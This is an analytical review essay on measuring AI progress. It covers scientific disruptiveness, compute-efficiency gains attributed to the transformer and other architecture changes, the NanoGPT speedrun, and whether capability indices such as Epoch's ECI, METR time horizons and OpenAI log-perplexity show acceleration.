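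Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains when they exclude papers without references. They also found that their critics' data included millions of editorials, book reviews and books, including *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which has no references. They cite nearly 100 other studies that report a decline, drawn from an inventory they helped compile.

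The two teams' numbers are closer than their papers' titles suggest. In the regression by Holst and colleagues, the drop between 1944 and 2011 shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04 once they allow for papers without references, so most of the decline in their data was an artifact. With a similar adjustment and different data, Park and colleagues get a drop of 0.08.

These findings are weak evidence about AI because the data end around 2010, before AlexNet, and Park and colleagues themselves mention several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI.

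### Research attention after AlexNet and the transformer

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (October 2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues analyzed 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each breakthrough draws researchers toward it and so uses up the variety of ideas that the next one depends on.

Their first measure is how unevenly researchers spread their attention. For each paper they took the ten most distinctive keywords in the abstract, and for each year they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 for decades, including the years after AlexNet, then began rising in 2017 and reached 0.33 within eight years.

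A field with only four keywords, used 100 times in total, can illustrate the size of that change. If the keywords account for 9, 20, 31 and 40 uses, the coefficient is 0.26. If they account for 6, 17, 32 and 45, it is 0.33. The field has narrowed noticeably, but the less popular topics have not disappeared.

The timing doesn't quite fit the explanation, because the transformer paper appeared in June 2017 and could hardly have changed many abstracts that year. Lu and colleagues plot a three-year average, which can make a change appear to start early, so the real turn may have come in 2018 or later. The turn may also have had other causes, such as the general growth of deep learning.

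Their other main measure tracks ideas over time, where an idea is a noun in a title or abstract. An idea counts as established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next, and as dead after three years below that level. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and declined after each rise. The number of living ideas grew, leveled off and then fell below the researchers' estimated ceiling. The drop below the ceiling was slight after AlexNet and severe after the transformer.

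Nouns are a poor stand-in for ideas in this case. "Attention" was a common word long before 2014, so the transformer's central operation would not count as new. The transformer also left out recurrence, which produces no new noun. But the name of a new model or dataset counts as an idea as soon as ten papers a year use it. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used phrases instead of single nouns. Phrases would catch a term like "self-attention" but not the removal of recurrence. The ten-paper threshold is also fixed, so rare words pass it more easily as the field publishes more papers each year.

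The cycles are partly built into the method, because Lu and colleagues divided the years at 2012 and 2017 and fitted a separate curve to each period. The curve has six parameters, and the middle period has only about six yearly values, so a close fit there proves little. They concede that the data for the period after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, are too limited for a firm conclusion.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in structural biology and found similar rises and falls after two advances, high-resolution electron microscopy and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to computer science. But their measure can make a very important advance look minor. AlphaFold won its makers a Nobel Prize, yet it was followed by only a small rise in new ideas. Lu and colleagues think it mostly revived old questions.

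The study's strongest finding is probably its simplest, that 54% of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory ended in AI. This fits Tworek's complaint that everyone is refining the same thing. It would be harmful if the next architecture has to come from neglected ideas, but it could also be an efficient response to a design that can still be improved a lot.

These all measure what researchers write about, and are a poor guide to what models can do. Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025, while the number of living ideas was starting to fall. The leading companies also keep their best methods secret, so a new idea at one of them isn't counted until someone publishes it.

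## How much of the gain came from architecture

Researchers can measure how much compute a design saves without agreeing on whether it is new. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Gains from independent improvements multiply, so a fivefold gain and a twofold gain together give a tenfold gain. Most early studies treated the gain as one fixed number per improvement. But the gain can change with the amount of compute, and how much credit the transformer deserves depends largely on how much it changes.

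### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained public versions of well-known image networks until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so the compute required had halved every 15 to 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law made the same amount of compute about 11 times cheaper.

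A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes through the photographs or by doing less arithmetic on each pass. The designs differed a lot in which of these they did.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11× | 0.38× (more arithmetic) | 4.3× |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
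| EfficientNet, 2019 | 22× | 2× | 44× |

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections between feature maps, automated architecture search, and more suitable network sizes. Nearly all of these are architectural changes, made in several moderate steps. They ran few ablations, so they could not reliably estimate how much each step contributed. When they removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all, so they could not calculate the gain from adding it.

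The training recipe also affected the result. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its makers had stopped there, the total gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

Erdil and Besiroglu found a faster rate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), with compute needs halving about every 9 months. They think AlexNet's accuracy is too low a threshold and hides some of the progress. However, Hernandez and Brown also tried the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the 2015 network, and found a halving time of 17 months, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

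Neither study measures the gain from AlexNet itself, because no earlier system had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suspect that first-time achievements like AlexNet's account for more of the field's progress than later efficiency gains do.

### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. The researchers collected about 230 published results and ran almost no training themselves. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its number of weights and the amount of text it learned from. The formula allows the efficiency of both to grow exponentially over time.

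The trend gives a 22,000-fold gain when extended from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half as large. They estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, which would make compute the bigger contributor.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone contributed a gain of a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23% of the total gain, or about two years of ordinary progress. They were less convinced that the transformer was the one pivotal change, with little of importance after it, because efficiency did not seem to improve more slowly after 2018.

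That inference assumes the transformer gave a one-time gain. In the preferred formula, the transformer can lower the error by a fixed percentage, but it improves with scale at the same rate as the LSTM. Versions that allowed the rate to change fitted the data about as well, so the published results could not show which assumption was right.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, reverted one modern component at a time, retuned the learning rate each time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

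| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step for each weight | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

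None of these gains reaches 2, and they also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the changes together, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33, rather than the 3.55 implied by the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Removing a part from a design built around it makes the part look more valuable than it was when engineers first added it.

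As with the model changes that Patel and Han tested, these gains leave out stability, which RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules also improve.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

The next experiment compared three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and an early-style transformer with the same four parts undone. The largest model had 29 million weights. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to the lowest loss L it reached at each level of compute C:

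L = 1.9 + A / C^α

A larger α means that the model gets more out of extra compute.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same α, so the modern parts give a similar gain at every size. The LSTM's is clearly lower. To find what this does to the transformer's advantage, set the losses of the LSTM and the early-style transformer equal, and write C_L and C_T for the compute that each one needs:

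39.7 / C_L^0.067 = 74.9 / C_T^0.089

Solving for the ratio gives

C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_T^0.33

Ten times more compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.33, or about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was a factor of 77 for a typical notable model in 2017 and 352 for one in 2023. The 2023 estimate assumes 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, well below what the largest models used.

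The figure of 352 accounts for a mistake that Gundlach and colleagues think developers were making. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that size and text should grow at about the same rate. By 2023 this correction was worth a factor of 3.7. It is a change to the training recipe, and its value also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many developers had followed the earlier rule.

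The remaining improvements come to 2.6. Most of that is mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test and set at 2 based on other papers. Together, with rounding,

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be worked out from logarithms, which add up.

| Source | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
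| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |

Without the transformer, the other two factors would have given a gain of less than 10. Mixture of experts and most of the other small changes are also architectural, so architecture accounts for a little over 80% of this total.

The total still falls short of the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at 6.5-fold and suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small untested improvements could fill it. But their count starts in 2012, while the 22,000-fold figure starts in 2014. At Ho and colleagues' rate, eleven years would give a gain of about 200,000-fold, and the gap would be about 60-fold. Either the experiments missed much of the gain or the older rate is too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that the rate is too high because developers with more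 compute also tend to use better methods, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

### The same models, improving by 63% a year or not at all

When an architecture's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline architecture. For example, a developer might train a mixture-of-experts transformer of the same design every year and raise only the training budget. If the first model is 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, the second is 163 times as efficient and the third 266 times, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this rate of 63% a year from their curves. Compared with an ordinary transformer, which uses all its weights for each token, all three models are twice as efficient, so the yearly progress is zero.

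Both figures are correct. The first supports Byrnes's objection to the 8-month halving time and helps explain why Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown after 2018. But the 63% is misleading for forecasting how next year's models will compare with this year's.

Forethought thinks the advantage of mixture of experts may also grow with scale. One study estimates a 7x advantage at 10²² FLOPs, while another estimates 20x at only 10²⁰. If 7x is right, the total gain rises from 3,360x to about 11,800x, and the transformer's share falls from 72% to 63%. A change made inside the transformer would then account for more of the gain, which would weaken the idea that architecture has contributed little since 2017.

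### How far to trust the 352

The largest transformer in the scaling runs took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six FLOPs per weight per token. The figure of 352 is for a budget about 65,000 times as large, so a small error in α would make it very inaccurate. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860.

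The transformer's share varies much less than the total. Dividing 485 by the other two factors still leaves about 50 for the transformer, more than everything else combined. So the experiments are much stronger evidence for ranking the transformer first among the changes they cover than for any particular number.

The test may have been unfair to the LSTM. It had a single layer, and Gundlach and colleagues enlarged it only by making it wider. They tried two layers, which did worse at every size, but nobody would use 10²² FLOPs to train a one-layer network, and Google's recurrent translation system of 2016 used stacks of eight. The learning signal also traveled back through only 32 tokens at a time. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published hardly any work on scaling LSTMs.

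All the models processed passages of only 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, which probably also worked against the transformer. Its direct connections between distant words should help more with longer texts, so tests on whole documents might have shown a wider gap.

The experiments did not vary the data. Patel and Han did, and they attributed a larger gain to data than to changes in the models, but their comparison starts in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. The two results are compatible because most of the gain from architecture could have come with the transformer, and most of the later gain from data. The study also did not cover reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and that gain came from how the models were trained.

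### Other estimates of the transformer's gain

| Estimate | Basis | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Formula fitted to published language models | 9.6 |
| Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) | Published translation results | 20 to 50 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Published translation results | 61 over a 2014 system, 9 over a 2016 one |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training runs, extended to 2017 budgets | 77 |

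Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, whose paper only quotes it from Hernandez and Brown. The translation figures depend heavily on which system is used as the baseline. The figure of 61 comes from a comparison with one of the first neural translation systems, which had no attention. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 20 to 50, but its baseline is groups of convolutional networks that averaged their predictions, which multiplies the training compute for a modest improvement. The figure of 9 is probably the fairest, because its baseline is Google's recurrent system, a strong single model from the year before.

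Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on transformers of about 50 million and 110 million weights. They expected some changes to help at any scale and others to help mainly at large scale. Rotary position encoding and layer normalization were in the first group, but their gains shrank as the model grew, which does not fit that classification. The gain from rotary position encoding fell from 1.87 in the smaller model to 1.35 in the larger, and the gain from layer normalization fell from 1.84 to 1.42. These gains are similar in size to those Gundlach and colleagues reported.

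For the second class, they tested two ways of saving memory or arithmetic in attention. Both hurt the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and made little difference in the larger one, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. The last two numbers are doubtful, because the same table lists a lower final loss for both variants than for the unmodified model, which should put their gains above 1. The experiments covered only two model sizes and no LSTM, so they do not test the transformer's growing advantage.

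Nobody seems to have repeated the LSTM comparison independently. The closest study is a 2021 paper on speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, who also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 in which changing the architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent. Benchmark scores have not yet provided evidence either way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses them to estimate algorithmic progress, but its data included too few models at widely different compute budgets to look for an effect of scale.

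Estimates for recent years are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold per year between 2023 and 2025. That figure includes gains from everything developers do after pretraining, so it cannot be compared with the other estimates or divided between architecture and other sources of progress.

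### Rebuilding a ResNet

Image recognition allows a cleaner test, because ConvNeXt is an old convolutional network updated without attention. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Zhuang Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from ResNet-50 and reports top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after each change.

| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older training recipe | 76.1% |
| Modern training recipe | 78.8% |
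| Layers distributed differently between early and late stages | 79.4% |
| Input cut into patches | 79.5% |
| Separate kernels for each map, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6% |
| Kernels of 7 × 7, applied earlier in each block | 80.6% |
| GELU instead of ReLU, and fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5% |
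| Separate layers for shrinking the maps | 82.0% |

ConvNeXt improved on the old ResNet's ImageNet accuracy by 5.9 points, from 76.1% to 82.0%. Of that gain, 2.7 points came from a new training recipe, before any change to the architecture. The recipe used 300 passes through the data instead of 90, the AdamW optimizer, and more aggressive alteration of the training images. The comparable Swin Transformer scored 81.3%. Anyone who had compared it with the old ResNet would have credited attention with the whole gap of 5.2 points, although the recipe alone accounts for slightly more than half of it.

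The other 3.2 points came from architecture, in nine steps. The largest step added 1.0 point, but it also widened the network, so some of that gain came from extra computation. None of the steps involved attention, though several of the ideas came from transformers.

Convolution does not seem to fall behind at larger scale either. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Samuel Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks with budgets from 400 to 110,000 processor-hours, and the loss fell steadily as a power of compute. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the best network reached 90.4% accuracy, level with the transformers. They took the transformers' results from other papers, so differences in training could hide a modest gap, but a gap like the LSTM's would have been hard to miss.

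Architecture probably seems to matter less in vision because the transformer was compared with a stronger alternative than the LSTM. A modern convolutional network already runs in parallel, has residual connections, and assumes, usually correctly, that nearby pixels belong together. The LSTM had to compress all the earlier text into one hidden state. In language, too, designs without that kind of bottleneck perform similarly, as the transformer and the redesigned xLSTM do. Removing a bottleneck may bring a large gain, and the choice among designs without one may matter much less.

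That would also explain why the 44-fold gain in images came mostly from architecture. AlexNet had no residual connections or batch normalization, so its successors had serious obstacles to remove, and they had removed most of them by 2020.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Skarupke cites as an example of many small improvements, shows how far such improvements can go without a new architecture. Entrants all use the same eight GPUs to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text.

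METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together the records cut the time 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes, so the average record was only about 4.6% faster than the one before. By June 2026 the record was 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which brings the total speedup to 35-fold.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, after entrants had applied most of the well-known techniques. It then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months, often through ideas that nobody had published elsewhere.

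A METR researcher used Anthropic's Claude to help sort the records by how difficult each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, produced a 21-fold speed-up, which leaves about 1.5-fold for the deep ones. The only idea rated a breakthrough was Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used in large models such as Kimi K2. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3-fold, and those invented for the contest 1.6-fold.

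Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that architecture contributed more than any other category, whereas Skarupke gives optimizers half the credit. Architecture here means changes within a transformer, such as a new activation function or an extra skip connection. The ranking is rough because many records combined several changes, and Gundlach had Claude assign each record to one category.

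AI agents have also begun to contribute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks in spring 2026, on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer. The better agent cut the training steps needed from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% improvement. The runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours.

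The speedrun is a limited guide to the whole field because its rules fix the size of the model and the data, and some winning tricks are tuned to that size. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some will not work on larger models, although a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights showed only slightly smaller gains. The contest could also miss a change like the transformer, whose advantage is much easier to see with more compute.

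The speedrun provides a check on the ablations. Gundlach's experiments imply a gain of 2.85 between 2019 and 2023, while the pace of the speedrun implies 6.77 for the same years. Some of the difference could come from tricks that work only in the contest, but Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some real improvements too.

Gundlach estimates that improvements of this kind raised efficiency about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with size and data held fixed. At that rate, small improvements would take about nine years to equal the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at a similar scale.

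## Whether the measures show acceleration

A design can save compute without making models improve faster, so the pace of progress must be measured separately. Researchers usually plot performance against time and look for a bend. Whether they find one depends partly on the plot's scale, and the winners of the ImageNet competition are a simple example. The table gives top-5 error rates for systems trained only on the competition's images, which is why it lists AlexNet at 16.4% instead of 15.3%.

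| Year | Winner | Error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

On a logarithmic scale, the pace of progress rose sharply in 2012 and mostly stayed high. The error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and in 2015 than in AlexNet's year. Progress after 2012 looks slower in percentage points, because AlexNet's year has by far the largest fall, at 9.4 points. But a fall that large was impossible once the error rate had reached 6.7%.

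The research group AI Impacts looked for a jump at AlexNet worth more than ten years of previous progress and did not find one, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. As the table shows, the 9.4-point fall in the error rate was worth about four years at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, or about five on a logarithmic scale. Most people would still call that an acceleration, but the comparison is fragile because the earlier "trend" consists of two competitions.

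### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Language models have no single test like ImageNet that covers the whole period. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI therefore links many benchmarks into one scale, the ECI, with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a:

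predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models one, two and three units above it should score 73%, 88% and 95%. A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from models that took overlapping sets of tests. The overlap makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no useful test covers both. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

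### Epoch AI's search for a bend

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three use only straight lines: one line throughout, a line with a possible break, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five can bend upward. The mildest steepens only slightly, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

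A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and measured the error. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

The two separate lines predicted best across the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about whether it sped up once or kept accelerating.

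WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in slope. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into human working time and finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. A language model estimated the human times, so this measure is less reliable than METR's.

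In a later analysis, using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A straight line fits the scores in each period, so on this scale progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate until at least June 2026.

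The date of the change is less certain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that it came in April 2024 for the ECI, with a 90% increase in pace, and in October 2024 for time horizons, with a 40% increase. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that "reasoning models" is a loose label, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

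The scores of November 2026 may be the start of another bend. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168.0 on November 12, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later. A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the trend but just inside the interval. Luck could explain one score that high and is less likely to explain two from different companies, although the two models took many of the same tests.

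The line for the best score also combines companies that may have sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's alone and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by about 23 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates depend heavily on the models chosen as end points. But if they are about right, each company accelerated once, and the industry's best score rose at a steady rate while the leading company changed.

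### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit than index points. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is one hour and k is 0.8, the model should succeed on 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task far sooner than a person would, but it will fail at about half of such tasks.

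Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated how the doubling time had changed from year to year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later fit by METR and its uncertainty.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
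|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's fit, as given by Metavert | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7.1× (5.0 to 11) |
| METR's faster estimate, for recent models | 105 days | 11× |

In two years, a one-hour horizon grows to 11 hours at 3.3-fold annual growth and to 121 hours at 11-fold. The table therefore shows a large acceleration since 2024. Its evidence of further acceleration since 2025 is weaker, because the 105-day doubling time lies inside the 95% interval of the 129-day estimate and the periods overlap.

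METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough, but this hardly affects the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changes because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

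An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Stronger people finish faster, so METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than measured.

The bigger problem is that the best models are close to exceeding what the test can measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new figures were mostly within the old margins of error. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released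 two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed the human times for them instead of measuring them.

According to Metavert, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what the task set can measure. The horizon is therefore least certain in the months when it seems to grow fastest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the chart also has gaps because METR sometimes skips releases or measures them late.

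METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure." The new tasks raise the upper limit of what can be measured, but somebody still has to estimate how long a person would need for work that takes weeks.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

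In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own projects. Cotra, Denain and a third METR researcher fitted two connected lines to the figures, excluding the unreleased model in OpenAI's chart. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between 4 and 10 depending on the method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

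These numbers look small because they are logarithms. A fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token by about 17%, since e^0.156 is about 1.17. At the earlier pace, that probability rose by about 2% a year.

The acceleration may be even larger in terms of effective compute. If effective compute grows exponentially, the power law for pretraining predicts that the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by fewer points each year. Even a steady fall in points would require effective compute to grow faster than exponentially, and OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast.

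The size of the change is uncertain, though. The test contains only code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the dull decisions that can improve pretraining, and a developer who raised that share could lower the loss on code without improving the model's predictions of other text. OpenAI admits that the test set is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

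Another problem is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's errors on it add up to 800, giving a log-perplexity of 0.80. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 longer tokens and the total error is the same, the log-perplexity rises to 0.84, although the model predicts the file equally well. A change like this could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper, but it could not produce a fall among models that all use the newer tokenizer.

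The unknown minimum also makes the figures hard to interpret. OpenAI's unreleased model scores 0.732, down from the 0.76 at which solutions to open mathematical problems began to appear. If the minimum for this code is 0.50, that drop removed 11% of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.70, it removed almost half. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names four difficulties, including the unknown minimum.

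### A break in one measure and not in the others

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began improving several times as fast, scores on tests of ability should probably have risen faster too. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching speedup in early 2026, either in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note that had received less review than METR's usual reports. They think models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing log-perplexity, and the balance between the two kinds of progress may have shifted over time.

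*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's September scores put the gap at 18 points. At the pace of non-reasoning models, that gain would still take three years, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o.

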